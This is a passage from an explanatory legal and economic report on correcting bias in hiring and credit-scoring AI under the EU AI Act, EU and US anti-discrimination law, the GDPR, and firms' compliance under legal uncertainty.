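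Kgomosotho reads the Act more broadly, as recognising three sources of discrimination: the data, the design of the algorithm, and the way people use the system. On this reading, the risk management duty in Article 9 covers the design, and the technical measures include metrics for both data and outputs. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which turns the Act's requirements into checks for assessors, goes further and reads Articles 10 and 27 as requiring firms to prevent discriminatory outcomes. Its checks include fairness metrics for algorithms and a search for gaps in the data.

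The wording of Article 10 supports Meding's narrow reading, and neither that article nor Article 27 contains a general duty to prevent discriminatory outcomes. Even on that reading, the software company still has to examine its shortlists. Meding accepts that Article 9, which applies to the whole system, indirectly requires providers to identify discrimination problems. Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system itself, and Annex IV requires a record of potentially discriminatory impacts, which a firm can hardly compile from the training data alone. The dispute matters more once the firm finds a gap. If Article 10 covers outputs, the firm must take "appropriate measures" against the bias. If only Article 9 does, the firm may leave the gap in place as long as the remaining risk is acceptable. No court has had reason to decide the point, because the duties for hiring systems do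 not apply yet.

### Testing in one place, using in another

Article 10 requires the provider to consider the geographical and behavioural setting in which the system is intended to be used. The provider often cannot know where its customers will use the system, but it defines the intended use in its own instructions and sales materials. A software company might describe its product as a tool for shortlisting applicants for retail jobs, which covers both a supermarket chain in Hamburg and a jeweller in rural Portugal, even though their applicants are very different.

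Even with identical applicants, the customer's settings can change the result. Suppose the software company tested its system with a pass mark of 70 points, which 50% of men and 46% of women reached. The chain has few vacancies, so it raises the pass mark to 85, which 20% of men and 15% of women reach. Women's pass rate has fallen from 92% to 75% of men's, and the provider's test report does not show this drop.

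Lewicki, Lee and colleagues (2023) argue in *Out of Context* that the generic AI services large technology companies sell to many customers are poorly suited to ensuring fairness, because fairness depends on context. They also argue that customers often lack the information, skills and access to find and fix problems in a system they do not control. The researchers criticised the draft AI Act for overlooking these problems. The final Act requires the provider to supply instructions for use, but these must describe the system's performance for specific groups only "when appropriate".

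The Act requires less of the chain. The chain must use and monitor the system as instructed and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If it has reason to think the system endangers fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authority and stop using the system. It has no explicit duty to measure fairness. The new Article 4a allows deployers to process sensitive data to detect bias, but states that it does not oblige them to look for it.

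The two firms may also disagree about what is fair. The software company may have designed its system to reject equal shares of qualified men and qualified women, while the chain has promised its staff that it will shortlist men and women at equal rates. The chain can't retrain the model, and a lower pass mark for women might be unlawful. It can ask the supplier for another version, change supplier or accept a fairness measure it did not choose. According to *Designing for Ethical AI*, employers remain ultimately liable for adverse effects and should therefore scrutinise how a vendor assessed bias.

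Laux and Ruschemeier find a similar mismatch in the rules on human oversight. The provider must enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But this bias occurs among the deployer's staff, partly because of how the deployer organises their work. If the chain's recruiters have two minutes for each application, they will probably accept the ranking, whatever warning the software company puts on the screen.

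### Two tests for one system

Like the bank, the chain could lose a discrimination case even if both it and its supplier complied with the Act. Kgomosotho cites recital 45, under which the Act does not affect existing EU law against discrimination. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but Article 26(3) is. Under that article, a deployer's duties to follow the instructions and assign human oversight do not affect its other obligations under EU and national law. Meding discusses the counter-argument that a specific law, such as the AI Act, prevails over a general one on matters that both cover. But on his narrow reading, the Act rarely covers outputs, so this argument would seldom help a firm.

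An authority applying the Act will examine how the software company managed risk, mostly before the sale, while a court in a discrimination case will examine what happened to the people who applied to the chain. If the software company's file shows that it rejected the version with the two-point gap because fewer people on the shortlist would have been qualified, an authority might accept that as an appropriate balance. A court might decide that the version with the five-point gap was unnecessary, because an employer who interviews everyone on the shortlist can cope with a few more weak candidates. The claimant would normally sue the chain, which did not make this choice and may not have known about it.

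Conversely, if the software company never examined its data, it would breach Article 10 and risk a fine, even if its system happened to shortlist men and women at equal rates and no applicant had a claim.

The Act also does not set up its own procedure for people who think a system has discriminated against them. Article 86 gives a rejected applicant the right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The chain must provide this explanation, although the software company knows the model better. Deman thinks the right is unlikely to extend to the technical documentation. The applicant may therefore learn that a career break lowered her score, but not how many other women missed the shortlist for the same reason.

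## When is correcting for unfairness itself unlawful?

A firm can break discrimination law by correcting a gap between groups, because a correction that treats people differently on the basis of a protected characteristic is lawful only under narrow exceptions. The AI Act's duty to take "appropriate measures" against bias does not remove this limit. A firm must also know who belongs to which group to measure a gap, and EU data protection law restricts the use of some of that information.

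### Three points at which a firm can correct bias

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the bank that approves 60% of men and 50% of women. It lends to everyone who scores at least 600 points, so 600 men and 500 women get loans. To narrow the gap, the bank or its supplier can change the training data, the training process or the final decisions.

Reweighting, a method devised by the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, adjusts the training data. Suppose the supplier has 2,000 past decisions to train the model on, in which loan officers also approved 600 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. The officers approved 55% of all applicants, and half the applicants were women, so approved women would make up 27.5% of the records if approval were unrelated to sex. They actually make up 25%. Reweighting therefore counts each approved woman as 27.5 ÷ 25 = 1.1 records. By the same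 calculation, each refused woman counts as 0.9 records, each approved man as about 0.92 and each refused man as 1.125. In the weighted data, the approval rate is 55% for both sexes. The supplier trains the model on these data, and the model then scores every applicant by the same formula, which does not use their sex.

The legal risk depends on why the officers approved fewer women. If they undervalued women, the weights correct a biased record. If the women in the sample had lower incomes and the officers judged them correctly, the weights train the model on a pattern that does not exist. A man who is refused could then argue that the bank had built a preference for women into its score.

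A firm can also change the training, for example with the exponentiated gradient method in the free toolkit Fairlearn. The developer sets a limit, such as a gap of at most two percentage points in approval rates. The algorithm trains a model, measures the gap, raises the penalty for decisions that widen it and trains again. It ends up with several models and picks one at random for each applicant, which a bank might find hard to explain to someone it refuses.

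The finished system does not need an applicant's sex as an input, but it may rely on proxies. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) cites research by Michael Lohaus and colleagues on several methods that enforce demographic parity. Their decisions about individuals were statistically indistinguishable from those of methods that openly adjust each group's results. A bank that removes sex from the inputs may therefore still favour one sex in practice.

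The simplest correction changes the final decisions by setting a separate cut-off score for each group. Suppose another 100 women score between 570 and 599. If the bank lowers the cut-off for women to 570, it approves 600 people of each sex. But it then refuses a man with 580 points and lends to a woman with the same score, and the only difference between them is sex. This fits the definition of direct discrimination, whatever the bank's motive.

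The exceptions to the ban on direct discrimination cover cases such as a women's clothing brand hiring only women as models, an example from *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025). The bank would instead have to rely on the rules for positive action, the EU's term for measures that make up for a group's past disadvantage.

### The EU's limits on positive action

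EU law allows member states to permit positive action but generally does not require them to. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) notes that some national laws on positive action do not cover the private sector. A private bank would therefore first have to check whether its country's law allows it to favour women at all.

The Court of Justice set the main limits in three cases about jobs. In *Kalanke*, two equally qualified employees of the Bremen parks department applied for the same post as section manager. Women were under-represented at that pay level, and the post went to Ms Glissmann rather than Mr Kalanke (Brems 1995, *Case Law*). In 1995 the Court rejected the German rule behind this decision because it gave women "absolute and unconditional priority". The Court reasoned that such a rule goes beyond equal opportunities and replaces them with equal representation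 (judgment reproduced on Lexploria).

Two years later, in *Marschall*, the Court accepted a similar policy. This employer also preferred equally qualified women where they were under-represented, but under a saving clause it assessed every candidate individually and could choose a man for reasons specific to him.

*Abrahamsson* (2000) concerned Swedish rules on university appointments. According to XpertHR's case note *Sex discrimination*, the rules gave automatic preference to sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex unless the difference in merit was so great that the appointment would no longer be objective. The Court rejected this preference because it allowed a university to appoint a woman over a better-qualified man.

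Weerts and her co-authors conclude from these cases that a preference is lawful only if it breaks ties, includes a saving clause and is proportionate. They suggest that an employer using a hiring system might meet these conditions by treating two candidates as equally qualified if their scores differ by no more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then preferring the one from the under-represented group. A person would still have to review each case and be able to decide otherwise. It is uncertain whether a judge would accept such a band. If a woman scores 0.90 and a man 0.92, a court might consider them equally qualified or the man better qualified.

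Tie-breaking makes less sense in lending, because a bank can often approve both applicants. If the bank believes that 580 points are as good as 600, it has no reason to refuse a man with 580. It could lower the cut-off for everyone, which would be much easier to defend, although the gap might remain. A bank with a fixed lending budget would be more like an employer with one vacancy, but it would still need a saving clause, which an automatic cut-off lacks.

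The *Test-Achats* case suggests that a lender could not defend the separate cut-off by showing that women with 570 points repay as reliably as men with 600, so that the two cut-offs reflect the same risk. A directive had let member states allow insurers to charge men and women different prices if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Court struck down this exemption in 2011 because an exemption "without temporal limitation" works against equal treatment, as quoted in JURIST's *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender* (2011). The exemption became invalid on 21 December 2012, according to the summary on vLex, a legal database.

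### The limits in the United States

US law draws a similar line, part of which is a fixed rule for employers. In the 1980s, public employment agencies adjusted the results of a widely used aptitude test by comparing each candidate only with others of the same racial group. Congress banned this practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Act forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-off scores or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that sets a lower pass mark for women in its hiring software would probably breach this rule if the software's score counts as a test.

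In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the city of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of promotion exams that 118 firefighters had taken in 2003. The results would not have allowed the city to promote any Black candidate to the posts then vacant, and it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. It held that unequal pass rates alone did not justify discarding the results, because an employer may take such a step because of race only if it has "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

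The majority also accepted that an employer may consider, before it gives a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. This gives firms a reason to correct bias while they build a system, before anyone has received a result that the correction could take away.

Neither of these employment rules covers loans, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating against applicants on grounds including race and sex. A US bank that set separate cut-offs for men and women would therefore also face serious legal risk.

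### When does a correction only remove bias?

Scholars disagree about how many corrections the strict rules on positive action cover. Weerts and colleagues report that Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, is among those who have compared group fairness measures to quotas. The comparison is strongest for separate cut-offs for each group, but it also applies to less visible methods. When base rates differ, a system can equalise approval rates or error rates only by treating people with similar risk differently. Weerts and colleagues call the results "hidden" quotas.

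They nevertheless think that lawyers apply the quota comparison too widely. Positive action gives people an advantage compared with a neutral starting point. If the original system was not neutral, a correction may only take away a disadvantage that the system had imposed. They see three places where people wrongly assume neutrality:

- The data may be wrong. If a prejudiced loan officer discriminates, a model that copies the officer's decisions discriminates too, and repairing the records prevents this.
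- The model may predict less accurately for a minority. A developer can include more examples from that group in the training data, and the predictions for everyone else need not get worse.
- The rule that turns predictions into decisions reflects a choice. Austria's employment service used predictions to give less support to job seekers with the poorest prospects, whereas Sweden used them to give such people more.

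Two American law professors support parts of this argument. Pauline Kim believes that a developer may use protected characteristics in training if the finished model does not use them. Deborah Hellman would go further and let a model use a factor only for the group in which it predicts well. If part-time work predicted default among men but not among women, for example, a bank could count it only for men. This would be risky in the EU, because a man who lost points for part-time work could complain that a woman with the same hours did not.

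In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, took a view similar to that of Weerts and her colleagues. The dating app Breeze asked whether it would be giving preferential treatment if it changed its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The Institute said it would not, and that Breeze had to take measures.

The main difficulty is that the data alone cannot show whether a gap comes from biased records or from real differences in circumstances. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that standard tools for equalising approval rates contain no assumption about how the error arose, so they may overcorrect and become positive action. A firm therefore needs outside evidence. The bank could compare men and women who scored just above 600. If the women defaulted clearly less often, the score would be underrating women, and the bank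 could look for the cause. If the cause was part-time work, the bank could remove that factor for everyone. This would be far safer than giving every woman 30 extra points, which Weerts and colleagues also think would rarely survive in court.

### Closing a gap by making one group worse off

Most fairness measures compare two numbers, so a firm can satisfy them by lowering the higher one. Philosophers call this levelling down. The bank could close its gap in three ways:

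| Correction | Men approved | Women approved | Gap | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 500 | 10 points | |
| Approve more women | 600 | 600 | 0 | 100 women gain a loan |
| Meet in the middle | 550 | 550 | 0 | 50 women gain a loan and 50 men lose one |
| Refuse more men | 500 | 500 | 0 | 100 men lose a loan and no woman gains one |

All three corrections satisfy demographic parity perfectly. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell explain why software tends to split the correction between the two groups. Developers usually ask for the most accurate model that satisfies the fairness measure. Reversing a decision loses the least accuracy when the model is least certain about it, and both groups have such decisions. Reversing 50 borderline decisions in each group therefore loses less accuracy than reversing 100 among women, which would include decisions the model is more confident about.

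The main example is a lung cancer screening system that misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. The developers can make it flag more Black patients as high-risk, which finds more cancers but causes more false alarms. At some point they cannot improve it further without an unacceptable number of false alarms, and a gap remains. A method that requires equality will then relabel some white patients as low-risk. More white patients will develop cancer without a warning, and no Black patient will benefit.

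Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran standard examples from two toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, including the reweighting method. In both, the gap closed partly because results for the better-treated sex got worse. The usual reports show only the difference between groups, so a developer would not notice the drop. They concede that these tests do not show how much of the loss was avoidable. They also cite a study of image recognition in which most fairness methods reduced the gap by finding fewer true cases in every group on average.

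Mittelstadt and his co-authors accept levelling down in some situations. If colleges have given men's sports far more money than women's and cannot afford to raise the women's budgets to match, they may have to cut the men's. A bank that had been approving men too generously could likewise have good reason to refuse more of them. US courts have accepted levelling down quite readily. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court let Jackson, Mississippi, close its public swimming pools rather than desegregate them. Mittelstadt and his co-authors consider EU law much more complex on this point.

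Their alternative is "levelling up", where the developer sets a minimum for every group. The bank might require its system to approve at least 80% of the creditworthy applicants of each sex, without requiring it to lower the rate for a sex already above that minimum. This protects men from needless refusals, but it usually reduces accuracy more, which in lending means more unpaid loans. The legal problem also remains if the bank reaches the minimum by giving women a lower cut-off.

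### The data a firm needs to find bias

A firm cannot compare groups unless it knows who belongs to them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids firms to use "special categories" of personal data. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, points out that four of the six characteristics in the equality directives fall into these categories: ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability and sexual orientation. Sex and age do not, so the bank can measure its gap between men and women under the ordinary privacy rules, but not a gap between ethnic groups.

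Van Bekkum illustrates the need for such data with an example based on a real Dutch audit. A public body looks for fraud among students who claim the higher grant for living away from home, using a system that considers their type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. All three factors look neutral, and the body can find out whether they disadvantage an ethnic group only by comparing them with the students' ethnic origin. Public statistics by postcode would probably not help, because they describe everyone in the area rather than just the students with grants.

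The GDPR allows firms to use sensitive data if people give explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, and a loan applicant may fear that refusing would harm her chances. Van Bekkum knew of no national law that allowed the use of sensitive data to correct bias. The original AI Act created an exception in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a. The conditions for providers of high-risk systems are essentially unchanged. The use of the data must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and all six conditions below apply. The right-hand column shows how they affect a supplier that wants to test its credit score by ethnic origin.

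| Condition | Effect on the supplier |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | It must consider artificial records first |
| (b) Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security | It must replace names with codes, for example |
| (c) Strict and documented control of access | Only authorised staff with a duty of confidentiality may see the data |
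| (d) No transfer to other parties and no access for them | It cannot send the data to the bank |
| (e) Deletion once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | It cannot keep the data indefinitely for future tests |
| (f) Written reasons why the use was strictly necessary | It must explain in its GDPR records why other data would not do |

Van Bekkum considers strict necessity a high bar. The Court of Justice accepts a measure as necessary only if no less intrusive one would work, and it expects the measure to be precise. The supplier should therefore decide in advance which bias it is looking for, and use a sample if that is enough. The condition on synthetic data is complicated because a developer needs some real sensitive data to produce realistic artificial records.

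The main change in 2026 extended the exception, under the same conditions, to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models (Article 4a(2)). According to the preamble, deployers can also cause bias, and bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk list, such as some tools that assess permit applications. Article 4a already applies, so that providers can test their systems before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

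The extension addresses part of van Bekkum's criticism of the old text. He objected that only providers could use the exception. He also mentioned Breeze, a dating app that the Dutch equality body had told to correct its algorithm. Because dating apps are not high-risk, Article 10(5) gave Breeze no right to use the data it needed. Article 4a(2) can now cover Breeze.

Van Bekkum's second objection was that the exception covered only biases in training, validation and testing data, so a provider could not use it to look for bias in the algorithm's design or to monitor the system in use. This limit seems to remain for providers of high-risk systems, because Article 4a(1) still refers to the duties on data in Article 10. The wording for deployers has no such reference, so the bank may have more freedom to examine its actual decisions than the company that built the system. Even so, the duty to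 delete the data makes continuous monitoring difficult. His third objection, that the Act does not specify which biases a provider must address, still stands.

Van Bekkum thought cooperation between providers and deployers should be compulsory. Article 4a does not require it, and condition (d) makes it harder because the bank cannot pass its applicants' ethnic data to the supplier. The bank may test its own decisions and the supplier may test its own data, but each sees only part of the problem.

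The GDPR also requires an ordinary legal basis for any use of personal data. Van Bekkum thinks providers can best rely on their legal obligation to examine their data for bias. Article 4a(2) creates no such obligation for deployers, so the bank would probably have to rely on its "legitimate interests" instead. It would then have to inform applicants and let them object. If many members of a minority objected, the remaining data might no longer represent the group.

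Article 4a removes an obstacle in data protection law but does not change the equality directives. If the bank finds that it refuses more applicants from an ethnic minority, it still cannot simply give them a lower cut-off. Once it has lawfully corrected the bias, it must delete the ethnic data, so it may no longer be able to calculate a different fairness measure if a court later prefers one.

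## What does the uncertainty do to firms?

A bank that has to correct its scoring system without knowing which correction an authority or court will accept can do more than the law turns out to require, or less. Economic theory predicts both, depending largely on how often authorities check and how heavily they punish. European firms report both in interviews, but interviews are better evidence of how firms see the law than of whether it has changed their conduct.

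### Why doubt can push a firm either way

The standard analysis comes from the American scholars Richard Craswell and John Calfee, who published it for lawyers in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and set out the mathematics in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985).

One of their examples is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. The law requires reasonable care, and the railway has to guess how much care a court will consider reasonable. If it guesses too low, it pays for all the damage. Let x be the risk the railway takes, for instance by running more trains. B(x) is its benefit from taking that risk, L(x) is the damage its neighbours can expect, and F(x) is the probability that a court will hold it liable. On average, the railway can expect to gain:

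B(x) − F(x) × L(x)

Call the best level of risk for society as a whole x*. At x*, a little more risk harms the neighbours exactly as much as it benefits the railway. Calfee and Craswell show that, at this point, extra risk changes the railway's expected gain at the rate:

[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*)

L′ and F′ are the rates at which the damage and the probability of liability rise with the risk. The term before the minus sign is the railway's gain from the chance that it will escape liability and leave its neighbours with the extra damage. The term after it is the cost of a greater chance of losing in court, where the railway would pay for all the damage, not just the extra. The railway takes too much risk if the first term is larger and is too careful if the second is larger.

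Firms can take too much care even if judges are unbiased. If judges are equally likely to be too strict and too lenient, a railway that takes exactly the right amount of care will still lose half its cases, so a little more care is often worth the money. Calfee and Craswell found that firms are most likely to take too little care when the right level of risk is close to zero, because they then have little damage to pay for. They also show that a firm that dislikes large losses will lean further towards too much care.

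Authorities enforcing the AI Act will fine firms instead of charging them for the damage, but the same two forces operate. Suppose the bank has three ways to respond to its ten-point gap. It can do nothing. It can spend €1 million on a moderate correction, such as dropping the factor that marks down part-time work and retesting the model. Or it can spend €3 million on a strong correction, such as rebuilding the model to close most of the gap. If an authority finds the response inadequate, the fine, legal fees and repairs together cost the bank €10 million.

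If the bank knows that the moderate correction is enough, it will choose that one. Otherwise it has to estimate the chance that an authority would find its response inadequate. Suppose it estimates 90% if it does nothing, 40% after a moderate correction and 10% after a strong one. The moderate correction then has an expected cost of 1 + 0.4 × 10 = €5 million. The table gives all the expected costs in millions of euros, first if the authority examines every system and then if it examines only 15% of them.

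| Response | Clear duty, all examined | Uncertain duty, all examined | Clear duty, 15% examined | Uncertain duty, 15% examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 9 | 1.5 | **1.35** |
| Moderate correction | **1** | 5 | **1** | 1.6 |
| Strong correction | 3 | **4** | 3 | 3.15 |

The bank makes the moderate correction at either level of enforcement when the duty is clear. If the duty is uncertain, the bank over-corrects when the authority examines everybody and does nothing when the authority examines few.

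Under a clear duty, the bank complies once the authority examines more than 10% of systems. Under the uncertain duty, the bank does nothing until the authority examines more than 20%, and above two-thirds it pays for the strong correction. Between 20% and two-thirds, the uncertainty makes the bank's choice more expensive but does not change it.

### Fines and other ways out

The traditional remedy for rare checks is to raise the penalty in proportion. If an authority examines 15% of systems, the cost of an adverse finding would rise from €10 million to about €67 million. Calfee and Craswell show that this can fail when the duty is uncertain, as it does in this example. At €67 million, the expected costs are again €9 million, €5 million and €4 million, so the bank over-corrects. Doubling the penalty to €20 million works better, because the expected costs are then €2.7 million, €2.2 million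 and €3.3 million, and the bank chooses the moderate correction. An authority could find the right figure only if it knew how firms estimate their chances of an adverse finding.

It could also grade the penalty by how far a firm falls short. If an adverse finding cost the bank €4 million after a moderate correction and €1 million after a strong one, the expected costs with every system examined would be €9 million, €2.6 million and €3.1 million. The bank would no longer have a reason to over-correct. Calfee and Craswell warn, however, that if the penalty starts at zero for the slightest breach, firms that still err will do too little.

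More care always reduces the railway's risk of liability, but a stronger correction for bias can itself be unlawful if it treats men and women differently. If the strong correction also carried a 20% chance that the bank would lose a case brought by refused men, again at a cost of €10 million, its expected cost would rise from €4 million to €6 million, and the bank would return to the moderate correction.

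The bank could also stop using the system. If the system earns €3.5 million before compliance costs, the bank would keep it under the clear duty, where compliance costs €1 million. Under the uncertain duty, if every system is examined, even the cheapest response has an expected cost of €4 million, so the bank would drop a system that could lawfully have earned it €2.5 million after compliance costs.

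### When uncertainty is useful

Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, argue that uncertain duties can make firms behave more sensibly when one duty covers firms in very different situations. Under a clear threshold, firms with widely different costs all take exactly the care required. If nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies, extra care always slightly reduces the risk of falling below it, so firms that can take care at lower cost do more than others. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci call this smoothing.

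The other mechanism is projection, in which people who have to guess what is reasonable for an average person start from their own situation. A bank with twenty data scientists may assume that a reasonable firm tests its model for every sizeable group of customers, while a start-up with two developers may assume that one comparison of men and women is enough. Each firm would do roughly what its resources allow, without the law having to list different duties for each.

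This argument works better for costs than for rights. It may be efficient for the start-up to test less, but a woman its system wrongly rejects suffers as much as one the bank wrongly rejects. Smoothing also depends on enforcement, because in the example a firm that expects few checks does nothing.

Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci also cite work by Ederer and colleagues, who found that uncertainty about how performance measures will be weighted can discourage gaming. The same could apply to fairness measures. If a firm knew that an authority would look only at approval rates, it could equalise those and ignore the creditworthy people it wrongly refused. If it does not know which measure will count, it has a reason to look at several.

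The argument that uncertainty harms firms depends on how authorities enforce the law. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov assume that regulators with limited resources pursue the worst violations, which are easier to prove and, according to a summary of the paper on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), may bring in more money. A firm that falls far short of the legal threshold therefore pays more than one that falls slightly short, but a firm gains nothing by clearing it by a wide margin, since compliant firms face no penalty. More uncertainty makes both extremes more likely, so it raises the firm's expected penalty.

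According to Baker and Raskolnikov, this is why large, well-advised companies lobby for clear rules and will accept less favourable rules if they are clear. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in a Yale law journal, finds that firms tend to take more compliant positions when there is less uncertainty.

### What European firms report

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) conducted 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, but not credit. The agency published the results in December 2025 as *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*.

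None of the providers or deployers interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance and business or legal risks, although some also looked for bias. Firms in the employment sector had the most experience with bias, but they improvised their methods. Because CVs often omit ethnicity, one provider tested for ethnic bias using nationality, which it admitted was a poor substitute. Another said that removing bias on one ground can have unknown effects on others.

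Several interviewees asked for practical help, such as templates, checklists and advice on how to measure bias. A deployer in education felt it had to write its own guidelines from whatever information it could find. Someone at a public body that develops and uses AI for benefits called the body "overly cautious and restrictive" and thought private businesses were more likely to push boundaries. This fits Calfee and Craswell's point about aversion to losses, because a public body gains little from a faster system and may fear a scandal more than a fine.

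Other interviewees thought the Act would help them. Some expected it to make competition fairer by forcing careless suppliers to improve, and one provider in education was glad that companies would have to behave ethically rather than choose to.

The other main study is *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), commissioned by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. It draws on 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants in October. The people consulted came from companies such as SAP, BMW and the online bank N26, smaller technology firms, and civil society organisations. Most supported the Act's aims, but companies described uncertainty and sometimes fear about applying it.

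Hacker and his co-authors report three responses that resemble the outcomes of the bank example:

- Avoidance. Some companies limit or avoid high-risk uses of AI even when this costs them business, and suppliers describe customers who hesitate to buy.
- Delay. Interviewees said that some firms were deliberately postponing full compliance until the supervisory authorities were in place.
- Extra effort. One industrial engineering company described its dilemma as whether to go beyond compliance, wait, or do enough to keep any penalty small. It disapproved of the last approach, which only makes sense if authorities grade penalties by how far a firm falls short.

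Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the recruitment software firm Empion, complained that firms which take the Act seriously are at a disadvantage while others ignore it. Her company had analysed its risks and tested its systems early. If enough competitors behave as she describes, a conscientious firm pays to correct its system and has to compete with firms that do not.

Customers also pass the uncertainty on to suppliers through contracts. Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the medical software firm Tiplu, described tenders that require a product to meet all legal requirements that may apply, now and in future. Such a clause does not help a supplier find out what it must do, but if an authority later rejects the supplier's bias tests, the customer can argue that the supplier broke its contract as well as the law.

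The most specific complaint about bias came from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies. It described a "compliance dilemma" for firms that need sensitive data to test for discrimination but do not know how to reconcile this with the GDPR. The alliance cited the exception in Article 10(5), which Article 4a has since replaced, and asked for explicit guidance on the safeguards needed to use the exception.

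Neither study gives a percentage of firms that are uncertain about their duties, and their samples are too small to support one. FRA cites a 2023 study by the German organisation Applied AI, which reviewed more than 100 business uses of AI. Applied AI classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify 40%. That study predates the final Act and covered only whether a system was high-risk. A firm that cannot answer that question does not know whether the Act's bias duties apply to it.

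### How banks reacted to the postponement

In January 2026, while lawmakers were debating the amendments to the Act, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby group for banks, called a delay to the high-risk duties the "highest priority" in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But the Commission had proposed to link the new date to the completion of standards and guidelines, with only six months for firms to adapt afterwards. AFME objected that this would leave firms working towards several unknown deadlines, and asked for a fixed date of 2 December 2027.

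Lawmakers chose that date for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring. This delayed the duties by 16 months, according to Morgan Lewis's *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). The law firm advised businesses to use the extra time to prepare, since the duties had not become much lighter. Banks welcomed the delay, Luke Clancy reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026) on the financial news site Risk.net.

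This request asked for both certainty and the longest delay on offer, since the Commission's proposal already made 2 December 2027 the latest possible date for these uses. It therefore does not show that banks would accept less favourable rules for the sake of clarity, as Baker and Raskolnikov would predict. AFME also wanted a further extension if the guidelines and standards were not ready by the end of 2026, which would have made the date conditional again.

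In its paper, AFME does not ask which fairness measure a lender should use or how large a gap between groups it may leave. Its only comment on bias concerns sensitive data, where it preferred a reference to the GDPR over the new Article 4a. The rest of the paper covers dates, paperwork and the choice of supervisor. This is only weak evidence that the choice of measure does not trouble banks, because AFME speaks for firms in wholesale financial markets and was responding to particular amendments. The postponement addressed AFME's complaint, which was uncertainty about when the duties would apply, but left open what would satisfy them.

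### Lack of skills, cost and lobbying

Some firms lack the skills to meet even a clear duty, which may be another reason they complain about uncertainty. FRA's interviewees knew about data protection and had become more aware of discrimination since an earlier study in 2020, but they rarely mentioned other rights. None of those working in education mentioned the right to education. One interviewee in public benefits felt they were "somewhat drowning" in guidelines and regulations, which suggests that another document would not help everybody. A firm without anyone who can calculate false negative rates would struggle just as much if the law named that measure and set a limit.

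Cost is another explanation. The bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with German rules on risk management in banks. It objected to doing the same work twice, and it could make that estimate only because it had a fairly good idea of what both sets of rules require. Jungheinrich, which makes forklift trucks, complained about having to produce and update 20 to 50 documents. A fixed limit on gaps between groups would not address either complaint.

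Reuters, as quoted in PYMNTS's *EU Slows AI Act Rollout While Industry Calls for Clarity Over Leniency*, reported that the Commission proposed the pause under pressure from large technology companies and the US government. Two civil society lawyers in the Bertelsmann study went further. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, said that businesses had helped cause the delays they were now citing as a reason to reopen the law. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie accused big technology companies of deliberately raising concerns at the last minute. Neither offered proof in the interviews, but both had followed the process closely.

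One way to separate these motives is to look at what firms ask for. A firm that mainly suffers from uncertainty should want clear rules even if they are strict, while one that wants weaker rules will ask for exemptions and delay. Hacker and his co-authors heard both kinds of request, often from the same people. Companies wanted technical standards, examples and a 20-page explanation of their duties, but also later deadlines, milder enforcement and less documentation. The uncertainty is probably real for most of them, but it is also a more respectable reason to ask for delay than the cost of compliance.

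### Who gains from vagueness?

Uncertainty costs large firms money but may give them an advantage over smaller competitors. Interviewees in the Bertelsmann study said that customers prefer established suppliers because they assume these suppliers' products comply. A large supplier can also pay lawyers to defend its choice of fairness measure and use the same legal opinion for thousands of customers. This is consistent with Baker and Raskolnikov, because a large company can want clarity and still be better placed than a start-up while the law remains unclear.

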